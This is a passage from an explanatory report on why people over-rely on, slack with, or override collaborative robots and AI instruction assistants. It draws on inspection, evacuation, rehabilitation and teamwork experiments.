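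Mol and colleagues switched between the four arrangements by changing only the spring stiffness and the downward force in a single control equation. Vianello and colleagues also switched roles by changing the robot's stiffness. The arm looks the same after such a change, so unless the robot signals it, people find out who controls what by pushing the arm and feeling how it responds.

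## Why do people stop checking a robot that usually gets it right?

Every design for sharing a movement leaves some errors for the person to catch, which they can do only if they keep checking. After a long run of successes, checking can seem pointless, and people may then check too little, which human-factors researchers call complacency. People may also make less effort because a partner covers the same task, which psychologists call social loafing. Or they may defer to a machine that seems to know more than they do, even if they have just started working with it.

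### What a run of successes teaches

Some loss of vigilance is sensible, and complacency means checking less than the expected time savings justify. In the fitter example, watching an arm that failed once in ten actions saved 0.24 minutes per panel. If the arm fails once in a hundred, the same watching saves 0.01 × 0.8 × 3 = 0.024 minutes, or about a second and a half, so the fitter may be right to look away and do something useful. The fitter has more reason to watch when failures are more serious. If an uncaught failure loses an hour and a caught one loses a minute, watching saves 0.01 × 0.8 × 59 = 0.47 minutes, or 28 seconds, per panel.

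A clean record is also weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate the chance that the next action fails, gives 1/(n + 2) after n successes and no failures. After 72 successes, that is 1 in 74. But the rule assumes that the next action resembles the earlier ones, and a robot arm that has placed 72 panels in good light may do much worse when low sun shines into its camera.

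People who check less also learn less about the robot. If a robot is wrong one time in ten and a fitter notices only half its errors, it seems to be wrong one time in twenty, so even less checking seems justified. Broken panels soon interrupt this loop because nobody can miss them, but a loose bolt inside a finished assembly may go unnoticed for months.

### Inspecting circuit boards after a robot

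Cymek and colleagues (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, tested whether people check less carefully after a robot has already checked. They recruited 44 students to search pictures of circuit boards for cracked capacitors, scratches and soldering faults, and excluded two under rules set beforehand, leaving 42 aged 22 to 30. Everyone saw the same 320 images in four blocks of 80, with 24 defects per block. The images were blurred except inside a small square that participants moved with the mouse, so the researchers could record how much of each board people uncovered and how long they took.

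About half of the participants worked alone. The others received boards on which a robot arm, Panda, had apparently already marked the defects in red, and they had to find any defects it had missed and remove any wrong marks. The marks covered all 72 defects in the first three blocks but only 19 of the 24 in the last, or 94.8% overall. Panda only moved a webcam over trays of boards on the other side of a partition, and the marks were scripted. The task took about 90 minutes, and participants received no feedback on their performance.

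Of the five defects that Panda missed, people working alone found 4.2 on average, and people working after the robot found 3.3. Yet the groups seemed to search equally hard. Both uncovered roughly 90% of each image, and both sped up with practice from about 19 seconds per image to about 11. They also gave similarly high ratings of their own effort, performance and responsibility for the task.

The evidence for the difference in detection is modest. The difference was about one defect per person, and the reported p-value of .029 looks one-sided, since the test statistic (Z = −1.83) corresponds to about .07 in a two-sided test. A one-sided test is defensible here because the researchers predicted the direction in advance, but the result needs repeating with more people. Scores varied more in the robot group (a standard deviation of 1.59, against 0.92), so some people may have kept checking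 carefully while others missed most of the five defects.

The evidence that the groups made equal effort is also limited. The statistical comparisons of search time and area left out the last block, where the misses occurred. People spent about 15 minutes on that block, as they had on the one before, so they did not suddenly rush. But with 42 participants, the experiment could reliably detect only large differences between the groups.

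### Looking without attending

Cymek and colleagues suggest that people in the robot group kept moving the mouse over the boards but thought less about what they saw. They cite a 2012 experiment by Manzey and colleagues in which people working with an automated assistant opened the information they needed to detect an error, but missed the error and did not know what the information had been. In a 2007 study by Sarter and colleagues, most pilots looked at the display showing the autopilot's mode but did not notice that the mode was wrong for the situation.

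If this explanation is right, looking at a board is poor evidence that someone is really checking it. Both groups would have seemed equally diligent to a supervisor walking past or in eye-tracking data. Telling people to look at every board would not have helped much, because they already did.

The groups also differed in how often they had something to find. People working alone had 96 unmarked defects to find. People in the robot group saw 240 boards before the first of their five unmarked defects appeared, and searching that long without success may make anyone less ready to see one. A third group, searching boards with almost no defects and no robot marks, would show whether the robot mattered or only the rarity of the defects. A reliable robot makes few errors, so a factory would face the problem in either case, but the remedy might depend on the cause.

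Nobody in the experiment touched the robot or worked beside it. A fitter who carries a panel with a robot arm can feel some errors without looking for them, such as a sudden pull to one side. But if the arm steers smoothly towards a pillar that its camera has missed, the fitter feels nothing wrong until the panel hits it. The result therefore applies best to errors that people can notice only by looking, such as a badly seated part in something a cobot has assembled. The experiment didn't test whether people can also hold a panel without attending to where it is going.

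### Is it social loafing?

Social loafing means putting less effort into a task when working in a team than when working alone. Karau and Williams found in a 1993 meta-analysis that people loaf more when nobody can tell who contributed what, when the task seems to have little value, when their partner performs well, and when their own work duplicates their partner's. Someone who inspects boards after a reliable robot has a partner that performs well and duplicates its work, so it is reasonable to expect them to loaf.

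In a 2022 study by Cymek and Manzey, two people checked chemical products one after the other. The second person saw that the first made almost no errors, checked less and less often, and missed more defects than people who worked alone. In the later study with a robot, people missed more defects without visibly checking less. They also felt responsible for the result, which one wouldn't expect if they had left the job to a partner. Complacency explains the misses at least as well as leaving the job to a partner does, and it doesn't require anyone to think of the robot as a teammate.

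The two explanations lead to different predictions. If people loaf because nobody can see their contribution, they should find more defects when each person's score is displayed. If they are complacent because the robot has been right so often, an early robot error should make more difference. Red marks from ordinary inspection software should produce complacency as easily as marks from a robot arm. Cymek and colleagues expected loafing to be strongest with a physical robot but did not compare the robot with software.

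An earlier experiment, reported in *Social Loafing with Robots* (Onnasch and Panayotidis, 2020), found no loafing in participants' performance. Participants filled gift bags with set numbers and colours of cotton balls, once separately from a partner and once together with them. The partner was either a human or a robot. The number of bags participants filled in six minutes and the number they got wrong did not differ between the conditions. Participants reported making the least effort when they worked together with the robot, although Cymek and colleagues describe this as only a trend.

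The gift-bag task is more like work in a shared workshop than the circuit-board task is, because people handled real objects to produce a joint result. But it measured how much work people did themselves, whereas the circuit-board task measured whether they caught the robot's mistakes. People can fill bags at full speed without checking the robot's bags, so their output doesn't show whether they were checking. Participants also thought the robot performed worse than the human partner, which would have given them less reason to leave the work to it.

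In both experiments, people's reports of their own effort didn't match their work. They reported less effort with the gift bags but did just as much, and they reported the same effort with the circuit boards but found fewer defects. A factory study that measures over-reliance only by questionnaire could therefore report a problem that doesn't exist or miss a real one.

### Following a robot through smoke

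People sometimes follow a robot that has no good record. *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment with a staged fire, which the Georgia Tech Research Institute describes in *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016). A robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot", controlled by a hidden researcher, led each of 42 volunteers, mostly students, to a conference room. For some volunteers, it first went into the wrong room and travelled in a circle twice. While the volunteers were reading an article behind a closed door, artificial smoke filled the hallway and set off an alarm. When they opened the door, the robot, now brightly lit, was pointing to an exit at the back of the building instead of the marked doorway they had come in through.

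All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, including the half who had seen it perform poorly. The other 16 took part in exploratory variations. In some of these, the robot stopped on the way to the conference room and an experimenter said it had broken down. In others, it pointed towards a dark room blocked by furniture, and some people still followed. *Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?* (R&D World, 2016) gives Robinette's count for all 42 volunteers, of whom 37 followed the robot, two waited with it and three left by the marked exit. The five who did not follow must therefore all have been in the exploratory variations.

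Complacency and social loafing don't explain this result well, because half of the 26 had just watched the robot make mistakes, and people don't usually slack when they believe their own safety is at stake. The researchers suggested that the robot became an "authority figure" under time pressure. In a later computer simulation by some of the same researchers (Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, 2020), a robot pointed one way while a crowd moved another. People were more likely to follow the robot if it gave an explanation, even an uninformative one, which fits the idea that people defer to signs of knowledge.

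However, deference is not always over-reliance. The hallway by which the volunteers had entered was full of smoke, and a machine apparently built for emergencies was pointing to another exit. Given what they could know, following it may have been reasonable, even for those who had seen it take a wrong turn. The dark room is a clearer case of over-reliance, but few people faced it. The result of 26 out of 26 also does not show that everyone would follow the robot. If one person in ten would refuse, a group of 26 would contain no refusers about 6% of the time.

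*Exploring Human Compliance Toward a Package Delivery Robot* (Washburn, Shrestha and colleagues, 2022) offers two other explanations. The first is selective attention. The paper reports that only a third of Robinette's participants noticed the doorway they had come in through, and people who don't notice an exit can't have rejected it in favour of the robot. The second is that people who have agreed to a small request tend to agree to a larger one, and the volunteers had already agreed to take part and to follow the robot to the conference room. They may also have assumed that no university would put them in real danger.

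Washburn and colleagues then had students in a university library follow a delivery robot that stopped at an alarmed emergency exit. In 14 trials with individuals or pairs of friends, nobody opened the door. This is weak evidence against deference because the robot only beeped, and many participants couldn't tell what the beeping meant. When it nudged the door, all three people who saw this thought it was malfunctioning.

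On another route, the robot stopped beside a similar door, and the researchers asked participants afterwards whether they had noticed it. Participants noticed the door in 6 of 14 trials when the robot beeped and in none of 6 when it spoke. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in nine, so it remains a hypothesis that an engaging robot keeps people from noticing their surroundings.

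Washburn and colleagues describe an experiment by Salem and colleagues that also raises doubts about the authority explanation. In it, 27 of 40 people poured orange juice on a plant when a robot in a home asked them to. People complied about as often when the robot had malfunctioned, but none of them gave its authority as the reason.

The setting also seems to matter a great deal. In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (2017), Robinette, Howard and Wagner had people in a virtual maze choose whether to use a robot as a guide. GTRI reports that in simulations without a realistic emergency, people did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. Other people also influence whether someone follows a robot. Nayyar and Wagner (2023) report in *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* that most people in their earlier simulations followed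 a crowd even when the robot suggested another way.

In *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (2021), Wagner, a co-author of the 2016 experiment, cites work by Boukas and colleagues in which a robot persuaded only about 12% of evacuees to follow it. He also warns that researchers cannot assume laboratory results predict how people react in a real emergency. Nayyar and Wagner have since run physical tests on nearly 70 people, using a smoke alarm and a robot pointing to an unfamiliar exit. Their 2023 paper describes the method but does not report how many people followed the robot.

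The evacuation studies are at most suggestive about hands-on work. The volunteers followed a robot they had just met through an unfamiliar building while an alarm sounded. A fitter who has used the same robot arm for a year knows some of its faults and can feel when it goes wrong. A new worker on an unfamiliar assembly is more like the volunteers, especially if something unexpected happens and the robot keeps moving as if it can handle it.

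### Tired or overloaded

A demanding task leaves people less attention for watching a robot. It can also make relying on the robot the right decision. In *Impact of Cognitive Load on Human Trust in Hybrid Human-Robot Collaboration* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024), 54 people built ten-block pyramids with a robot arm. They steered the arm by keyboard for some blocks and left the others to its software. They could take over before each of the robot's turns, but they lost the reward for that block if they did. If the pyramid collapsed, they lost all their rewards.

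Participants did the task three times in random order, once with a direct view of the blocks, once with only camera images and once with the camera images inverted. They trusted the robot more after the hardest version than after the easiest, as measured by a questionnaire (p = .049) and by the dictator game, in which one player decides how to split a sum with another (p = .021). Within the hardest version, though, people trusted the robot less the more their mental load had risen. A hard task may make the robot look good by comparison, but people who feel overwhelmed may think worse of everything involved, including the robot.

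The first result probably shows sensible reliance rather than over-reliance, given how people performed on their own. Under the threshold rule for relying on a robot, a less reliable robot can still be the right choice when the person is less likely to succeed alone or would need more effort. With the images inverted, people needed about seven times as long for a block as the robot did. Their effort had clearly risen and their chance of success had probably fallen, so the threshold was lower, while the robot performed consistently across the three versions. The experiment measured trust, rewards and the stability of the pyramid. It did not measure whether busy people overlooked the robot's errors, and participants were not allowed to touch the blocks.

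Earlier studies found different effects of mental workload. Guo and colleagues cite research in which people under a heavy workload relied more on a machine's suggestions, whether or not they trusted them. They also cite studies in which workload reduced trust, mainly when the person was supervising a robot instead of being helped by one. Supervision is itself mental work, so it adds to a busy person's workload without relieving them of other tasks.

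There is less evidence that people stop checking because they are tired. The circuit-board experiment lasted about 90 minutes, and the robot's errors came at the end, when everybody had been searching for an hour. If tiredness had caused the misses, people working alone should have missed more defects at the end too, but they found about 85% of those five defects, compared with 80% of all defects over the whole experiment. Robohub's *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks?* quotes Onnasch, one of the researchers, who expects motivation to drop more in longer shifts with routine work and little feedback. That is plausible, but the experiment did not test it.

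Lifting and carrying cause muscular fatigue, which screen-based studies leave out. A tired fitter has good reason to let the robot arm do more, because saving effort matters more when tired. But the fitter is also less able to push the arm off a bad path, and so needs to notice an error earlier at the end of a shift than at the beginning.

### When an AI assistant gives the instructions

An AI agent can also guide physical work through a phone, smart glasses or augmented reality (AR), which overlays instructions on the person's view of the task. The person still does every action by hand, but may let the software decide what to do next.

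In screen-based tasks, people often follow a wrong suggestion when they have no better answer. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence. People who saw the model's suggestions adopted 77% of the correct ones and 61% of the incorrect ones. When they rejected an incorrect suggestion, their own answer was right only 28.9% of the time. Similarly, a novice who doubts an assembly instruction may not know what else to do with the part.

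People may be less sceptical of instructions shown in augmented reality (AR) than of instructions in a chat window. In *From Following to Understanding* (2025), all 16 participants said they were generally sceptical of content from language models such as ChatGPT, but did not express similar doubts about the AR instructions they followed. Some described the instructions as part of the physical task. The paper suggests that the simple interface and the lack of visible sources may lead people to accept instructions uncritically. The evidence comes from interviews about trust, so it does not show how many people would have carried out a wrong instruction.

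People may also stop checking for their own mistakes when an assistant does it for them. *RegulAR* (2026) describes an AR system that recognises errors during a procedure and helps the user recover. Participants sometimes let it make their decisions, especially when they were uncertain or unfamiliar with the task. The paper doesn't treat this as bad in itself, since a person whose hands and mind are busy would otherwise have to diagnose each error while doing the task. But a person who stops diagnosing errors depends on the assistant to notice them all.

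An AI assistant asked to point out mistakes may not do so. *Omni-Life* (2026), a benchmark of real-time assistants, includes a case in which a user asks an AI model to watch them assemble a toy car and correct any mistake in time. The model commented on the initial alignment within the first second. It should have warned the user between 22 and 27 seconds that the toy's excavator arm was on backwards, but it stayed silent then and for the rest of the session. This is a single case, chosen to illustrate a failure. Still, a good assistant would also stay silent if everything were going well, so the user cannot tell approval from a missed error without inspecting the toy.

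People sometimes question poor guidance and still make mistakes. In *Lost in Instructions* (2026), blind participants used AI tools to assemble, operate and troubleshoot products. The guidance was often inconsistent or relied on visual cues, and one tool wrongly directed a user to the back panel. Participants spent 20–30% of their time asking for clarification, but the tools' answers seldom improved the guidance. Participants still misidentified and mishandled parts, one abandoned a task, and they came to rely more on human help. Because they had noticed that something was wrong and kept asking, their errors are better evidence of bad instructions than of complacency.

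The experiment most relevant to assembly would give people a wrong instruction at a known step, after a run of correct ones, and record whether they notice it before fitting the part, afterwards or not at all. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026), a survey of the field, calls for research on whether people can notice, correct, cancel and recover from mistaken assistance while continuing their task. It argues that these outcomes would reveal more than the rate at which people accept suggestions, which can be high because the assistant is good or because the user has stopped checking.

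## Do people's muscles also come to rely on a robot's help?

People can come to rely on a robot without forming any opinion of it. When a machine supplies part of the force for a movement, the person's muscular effort tends to fall with repetition, as long as the movement keeps going well. Rehabilitation researchers call this motor slacking. *Robotic Technologies for Hand Recovery After Stroke* describes it as slow and automatic, so it differs from the loss of attention that can follow a robot's repeated successes. It could happen even to someone who distrusts the robot and watches every movement closely.

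Making less effort is often sensible. For example, a fitter might let a robot arm bear the weight of a panel because the arm does that well. Slacking becomes over-reliance when the person has another reason to make the effort. Stroke patients need to make it because recovery seems to depend on effortful practice, and the fitter needs to be ready to push the arm off a bad path.

### A rule for muscular effort

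Emken, Benitez and Reinkensmeyer (2007), in *Human-robot cooperative movement training*, modelled how the muscles adjust from one repetition to the next:

next force = f × present force − g × error.

The error is how far the movement went off course, and the gain g sets how strongly the muscles correct it. The minus sign means the correction opposes the error, so if a leg swings too high, the muscles pull it down harder on the next step. The forgetting factor f is the share of the current force that carries over to the next repetition. If f is 0.9 and there are no errors, the force falls by a tenth with each repetition and is below half its starting level after seven.

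As the force falls, the movement drifts off course, and the second term responds to this error by adding some force back. The decline stops when the two effects balance, so someone working alone settles on a fairly low effort that leaves a small error. Under this rule, which has no term for trust, a robot that removes the error also removes the signal that would have kept the person working.

Suppose the robot follows the same kind of rule, with f_H and g_H for the human and f_R and g_R for the robot. Once both have settled, the person's force u no longer changes, so u = f_H u − g_H e, which gives u = −g_H e / (1 − f_H). By the same steps, the robot's force is −g_R e / (1 − f_R). Both respond to the same error e, so it cancels out of the ratio:

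person's force / robot's force = [g_H / (1 − f_H)] / [g_R / (1 − f_R)].

The figures in the table are illustrative, not measured. The person's forgetting factor is 0.9 and both gains are 0.2. The limb has a stiffness of 1 newton per centimetre, so a steady load of 10 newtons would push it 10 cm off course if nobody resisted.

| Robot's forgetting factor | Person's share of the combined force | Person's force (newtons) | Remaining error (cm) |
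|---|---|---|---|
| No robot | 100% | 6.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 83% | 5.9 | 2.9 |
| 0.9 | 50% | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.99 | 9% | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 1 (never relaxes) | 0% | 0 | 0 |

The robot that never relaxes keeps adding force until the error is zero, and with no error left, the person's force decays to nothing. If both start from zero, the person's force climbs to about 3.6 newtons in the first five repetitions, while the error is still large, so an observer who watched only those repetitions would see a person working hard. The person's force then falls as the robot takes up the load, to about 1.3 newtons after thirty repetitions and 0.5 after fifty.

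Errors are smallest with the robots that leave the person the least work, so a designer who judged these robots only by accuracy would choose the one that encourages slacking most.

### Ten walkers and a robot on one leg

Emken and colleagues tested their model on ten healthy people aged 23 to 39, who walked on a treadmill with a light robot attached to the left shin. As the leg swung forward, the robot pushed it upwards with a force that peaked at about 6% of the person's body weight. The push simulated an injury, because people had to learn to hold the leg down to step normally. The robot could also help them by cancelling part of the push.

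This help followed assist-as-needed control, which aims to give a person only as much help as they need to complete the movement. Emken and colleagues derived the robot's rule by minimising a weighted sum of the squared step error and the squared robot force. The solution sets the robot's forgetting factor at

f_R = f_H / (1 + λK²),

where K is the stiffness of the leg and λ is the weight on the robot's force. For any positive λ, the robot's factor is smaller than the person's, so its help fades faster than the person's effort. In earlier measurements on ten people, f_H had averaged 0.76 and K had averaged 3.0 newtons per centimetre. With λ at 0.1, this gives the robot a forgetting factor of 0.40.

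Without the robot's help, the walkers first stepped too high and then corrected this over the next 100 steps. When the push stopped without warning, they stepped too low, which showed that their muscles had learned to expect the push. With the robot's help, the first errors were significantly smaller, and the help faded as people learned. The help did not reach zero, partly because the robot treated ordinary variation between steps as error. The researchers then made the robot ignore variation within each person's normal range, and its help faded to nothing for all ten walkers.

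Four of the ten also walked with a robot whose forgetting factor was 0.90, above the human average. Once their walking had settled, the robot cancelled 62%, 88%, 99% and 117% of the push for the four walkers. When the push stopped, they showed significantly less sign of having learned to resist it. Emken and colleagues concluded that a robot must reduce its help faster than the person learns, or the person will come to rely on it completely.

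The experiment supports the model's general direction better than it supports an exact threshold. Only four people took part in the decisive test, and the researchers compared the robot's factor with an average from earlier experiments instead of each walker's own, although people differed widely (the standard deviation of f_H was 0.21). The robot's full rule also added some help in proportion to the push, regardless of the error. With a factor of 0.90, that help accumulates too, which may be why the robot cancelled more than the whole push in one case. In the illustration above, the person's share shrinks as the robot's factor rises, with no abrupt change when the two factors are equal.

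The robot also helped the four walkers from the first step of that test, so they never had to make much effort. They failed to build up a force, which is slightly different from withdrawing one they were already producing.

### Patients who let the robot lift

Research on stroke and spinal injury gives more direct evidence that people reduce their effort when a robot helps them. *Review of control strategies for robotic movement training after neurologic injury* (Marchal-Crespo and Reinkensmeyer, 2009) cites an experiment in which people with partial spinal cord injuries used 60% less energy when they walked in a robot that guided their legs fairly stiffly than when therapists helped them by hand.

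In another experiment they cite, stroke survivors reached for targets with a robot that estimated each person's weakness and supplied the missing force. The patients let the robot do most of the work of lifting the arm. When the researchers added a forgetting factor to the robot's rule, so that its help faded, patients made more effort and their tracking errors grew only slightly. This is stronger evidence for the model than the energy figure, because a stiff robot differs from a therapist in many ways besides how quickly its help fades.

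Marchal-Crespo and Reinkensmeyer proposed the "slacking hypothesis", that a robot could reduce recovery by encouraging patients to make less effort. The evidence for this effect on recovery is weaker. Physical guidance might also hinder learning because it changes the task, so patients practise a different movement from the one they need.

Clinical comparisons have had mixed results. In two trials that Marchal-Crespo and Reinkensmeyer cite, people with long-standing strokes improved their walking more with therapists than with a gait robot called Lokomat. In another, patients who had physiotherapy and trained with a different gait robot did better than patients who had only physiotherapy. *Robotic Technologies for Hand Recovery After Stroke* identifies only two trials in which robot therapy did significantly worse than the alternative. One used an early Lokomat that did nothing to counter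 slacking, and in the other a robot moved the wrists of patients who stayed passive. Both results fit the hypothesis, but neither trial isolated slacking as the cause.

Casadio, Tamagnone and colleagues (2013), in *Neuromotor recovery from stroke*, noted that no clinical rehabilitation trial had yet tested the slacking hypothesis directly. They also described a model of nine stroke survivors who practised extending an arm with a robot over ten sessions. Greater robot force was associated with less recovery of voluntary control, but the slacking effect was significant only in the least impaired patients, possibly because the others had little spare force to withdraw. The amount of voluntary control patients retained from one trial to the next best predicted how they fared in the three months after training.

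Some patients do not seem to slack. In *Performance-based robotic assistance during rhythmic arm exercises*, a robot gave more help when a patient's movement became less smooth. Its help did not increase over five trials, which the researchers took to mean that the patients had stayed equally active. The study had only two patients, so it shows at most that slacking is not inevitable.

Researchers also disagree about why effort falls. *A structural causal model for robot-assisted upper-limb neurorehabilitation* (Balasubramanian, 2026) proposes a causal diagram in which a robot's help affects the patient's effort through motivation, partly by making the task less challenging. In Emken and colleagues' model, effort falls even if motivation stays the same. A more absorbing exercise could keep patients working under heavy assistance if Balasubramanian is right, whereas Emken and colleagues' model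 implies that patients need to experience some error. Both explanations could be true, and Balasubramanian presents the links in the diagram as hypotheses to test.

Balasubramanian also suggests measuring assistance by dividing the size of the robot's force by the size of the combined force of person and robot. The result is 0 when the robot gives no help and 1 when the person makes no effort. If the robot supplies 6 newtons and the person 4 in the same direction, assistance is 0.6. If the person then eases off to 2 newtons and the robot increases its force to 8, assistance rises to 0.8. The arbitration weight α could stay the same throughout. Measuring the person's force is difficult and may require a model of how their arm moves.

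### A gait study that found no reliance

In *Selective control of gait subtasks in robotic gait training*, Koopman, van Asseldonk and van der Kooij (2013) tested for reliance by switching off a robot's help without warning. Twelve healthy people and six stroke survivors walked in LOPES, a powered exoskeleton around the legs and hips. When an ankle was below its target height, a virtual spring lifted it with 6 newtons of force for every centimetre it was too low, or 12 newtons in a stiffer setting. The help stopped for three steps at a time, at seven unpredictable points in the first 115 steps.

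If people's muscles had come to rely on the spring, their first step without it should have been lower than their normal step in the machine. In both groups, step height returned to normal without dropping significantly below it. The healthy walkers then took another 50 steps with continuous help, and their step height did not differ significantly from its level when the help began.

Koopman and colleagues had expected reliance and suggest several reasons why they did not find it. The stroke survivors could see the height of their latest step on a screen, which may have kept them trying. The springs were fairly soft, and 50 steps may have been too few for the healthy walkers to discover that they could do less. A low step can also make someone trip, so the body may treat an error in walking as more serious than one in reaching. Another difference from the 2007 experiment is that the healthy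 walkers had no load to overcome. The spring lifted their feet towards a target 15% above their normal step height, so they could let it lift them without reducing their usual effort.

With six patients, the experiment could easily have missed a small drop. It also measured step height rather than muscle activity, so patients may have changed how hard their muscles worked without changing their step height. Still, the result counts against the idea that any robotic help makes people slack. Slacking is probably more likely when help is strong, lasts a long time and hides errors the person would otherwise notice.

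### How assist-as-needed control tries to prevent slacking

A forgetting factor is one of several ways to limit a robot's help. A designer can also make the robot soft or have it ignore small errors. Another option is for the robot to wait until the patient starts a movement before helping, but Marchal-Crespo and Reinkensmeyer warn that patients may then push just hard enough to trigger the help and let the robot finish the movement.

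Another problem, as Koopman and colleagues point out, is that a robot that responds to errors gives more help when performance gets worse, whether the person is slacking, tired or unable to do the movement. A tired patient may need the extra help, but when a patient is slacking, it makes up for the missing effort and hides the slacking.

Kim, Moon and Choi (2026), in *Model Predictive Control-Based Assist-as-Needed Strategy for Reducing Motor Slacking*, tried to make it visible when a person wasn't putting in effort. Their software separately sets how much of the robot's planned force to apply and how much the person's push should count. It chooses both settings by predicting a fraction of a second ahead and balancing accuracy against unnecessary assistance and the person's contribution along the path.

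In the first test, one healthy participant followed a circular path with a 12 cm radius, applying too little force, then an appropriate amount, then too much, as instructed. The participant's share of the force along the path rose from 10% to 88% and then 100%, while the average tracking error fell from 57 mm to 19 mm and then 17 mm. By the end, the robot was resisting slightly instead of helping. The system could therefore distinguish these levels of effort, at least when a healthy person produced them on purpose.

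The second test compared the new controller with an ordinary error-based one and one that used a forgetting factor. All three received the same artificial pattern of human force, which for ten seconds fell to 45% of what the task required. The error-based controller immediately raised its help, which hid the drop, and the one with the forgetting factor did much the same after a delay. The new controller also raised its help, but at the same time it gave the person's force less weight, so the drop was visible in its settings. Over the whole test, the person's share was 28% with the new controller, compared with 60% and 54% with the others.

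Kim and colleagues count this lower share as a success because it shows the missing effort more clearly. Despite the paper's title, the test doesn't show that the controller reduces slacking. An artificial force pattern can't respond to the robot, whereas real patients might reduce their effort further if their push counted for less. The controller with the forgetting factor also followed the path more accurately, with an average error of 22 mm against 32 mm. The new method could help alert therapists or patients when a patient's effort drops, but Kim and colleagues have yet to test it on patients.

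### What happens at work

Researchers who study robots that help with physical work usually count a fall in human effort as a benefit. In *Enabling Scalable Kinesthetic Teaching via Observer-based Hand-guiding with Active Support* (2026), 16 people guided a robot arm by hand to teach it movements. A new controller significantly reduced their physical effort, and they preferred it. In *Context-aware collaborative pushing of heavy objects using skeleton-based intention prediction* (2025), a robot and a person pushed or pulled a heavy object together, and the person's effort fell in most of the experiments. Less effort is good for people who would otherwise strain their backs, but these results don't show whether people slacked, meaning that they gradually contributed less than the task required of them.

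The pushing experiments also suggest how a robot's help could leave someone unprepared. Heavier objects clearly took more effort without the robot, but effort did not differ significantly between objects when it helped, so people had less chance to feel how heavy each one was. If the robot suddenly stopped helping, they might push with too little force for the load. In Vianello and colleagues' sawing experiment, people similarly moved the saw a shorter distance just after taking over from a leading robot.

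Slacking could also give the robot more control over a tool that both partners hold, because a relaxed arm is usually less stiff than a tense one. In the earlier example of two springs pulling on one tool, the robot started with a weight of 0.75. If the person's arm relaxes to half its stiffness, the robot's weight rises to 0.86, even though the robot's settings are the same. A fitter who has eased off over many good carries may therefore have less influence on the next one than they expect.

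Some researchers have deliberately made a robot less accommodating. *Imposing Motion Variability for Ergonomic Human-Robot Collaboration*, by Zolotas, Luo and colleagues, compared two ways for a robot to hand objects to a person. One restricted how much the person had to move, while the other regularly varied where the robot offered the object. With the varied handovers, people rotated their torsos and shifted their weight more, and their posture scored better on common indicators of ergonomic risk.

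Zolotas and colleagues argue that robots designed only for immediate comfort may make workers complacent and erode their skills. Their experiment supports only the narrower claim that varied handovers can get people moving and improve their posture. They measured movement and posture, not muscular effort or reliance, so the experiment doesn't show that variation prevents slacking. The idea fits the model, since errors are less likely to fade when the movement changes each time. But workers also have to look for the object each time, and an unpredictable handover could be annoying, or dangerous if the object is sharp or heavy.

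Exoskeletons are a closer parallel to rehabilitation robots because the wearer's muscles and the machine move the same joint. *Biomechanics and energetics of walking in powered ankle exoskeletons using myoelectric control* compared an exoskeleton controlled by electrical signals from the wearer's muscles with one controlled by mechanical information from the device itself. People used a calf muscle differently with the two, which the researchers attributed to slacking. They proposed that wearers whose muscle signals drive the device can slack only so much, because the software amplifies weaker signals more, which also amplifies the noise and could eventually make walking unstable. This is a hypothesis about walking, and it may not apply to lifting.

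An exoskeleton that supports a worker's arms with a fixed spring is a simpler case because its force does not grow when the worker does less. The model therefore predicts that the worker will keep supplying the rest of the force. A laboratory session of a few hundred movements is too short to show whether months of such support weaken the muscles.

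## Why do people override or avoid a robot that would do the job well?

A fitter may take a panel back from a robot arm that was carrying it well for one of three reasons. They may have misjudged the arm's ability or their own. They may have seen the arm fail and fear that it will fail again. Or they may know exactly how good it is and still want to do the job themselves. A researcher counting interventions would record the same event in each case. But accurate information would change the mind of a fitter who had misjudged the arm, and more experience with it might reassure one who was afraid, while a fitter who wants to keep control may have no mistaken belief to correct.

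### Misjudging the robot, or oneself

One hypothesis is that people rely on automation when they trust it more than they trust themselves. *Human Leading or Following Preferences* (Noormohammadi-Asl, Fan and colleagues, 2024) describes this hypothesis as well accepted but notes that some findings contradict it. If it is roughly right, people can under-rely on a robot they judge correctly because they overrate their own skill.

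The fitter in the earlier example succeeded 90% of the time and should have relied on any arm with a success rate above 80%. If the fitter believes their own rate is 97%, the same formula gives a threshold of 87%. They will then refuse an arm that succeeds 85% of the time, even though using it would have saved them a quarter of a minute per panel. Telling them more about the arm won't help, because they have misjudged their own success rate. In Dzindolet and colleagues' experiment, the students who preferred their own decisions to those of a far more accurate aid may have made the same mistake.

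### Flying with "Alice"

Qin, Lee and Sajda (2025), in *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task Affects Team Performance*, tested how people behave when they believe a teammate is an AI. Teams of three flew a virtual spacecraft through rings. One member steered left and right, another steered up and down, and the third controlled the speed. Each saw the course from a different window, and random turbulence forced the two who steered to keep correcting.

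In 12 teams, an experimenter with an electronically altered voice controlled the speed as "Alice", whom the researchers introduced as a state-of-the-art AI agent. The other 10 teams had three participants each. Over three sessions, the teams with Alice passed significantly fewer rings (p = .0001). The participants who steered in these teams also pressed their controls much more often around each ring than those in the other teams. The difference was more than two and a half standard deviations in both steering roles, converted from the paper's test statistics. Qin and colleagues suggest that people were compensating for what they saw as Alice's shortcomings, and that this disrupted the team's coordination.

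The main problem with this explanation is that Alice was an expert. The experimenter who played Alice knew the task well and had practised behaving consistently, whereas the speed controller in an all-human team was a novice. The two kinds of team therefore differed in the speed controller's skill as well as in what the other members believed about the controller. Alice also used a monitor and keyboard instead of a virtual-reality headset and hand controller. The all-human teams took part in the study's first phase and the teams with Alice in its second, and the paper describes no random assignment between them.

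Novices may find an expert hard to fly with, so the poor results may not be due to the AI label. If Alice flew faster, the others had less time to line up each ring and would have needed more corrections in the few seconds around it. Speed controllers in both kinds of team pressed their controls about equally often, but a long press counted the same as a short one, so this doesn't show that they flew at similar speeds. Three novices may also adapt to one another as they learn, which is harder with a partner trained to behave the same way every time. The gap in performance was not significant in the first session but was clear in the second and third, which could mean that the all-human teams were learning together.

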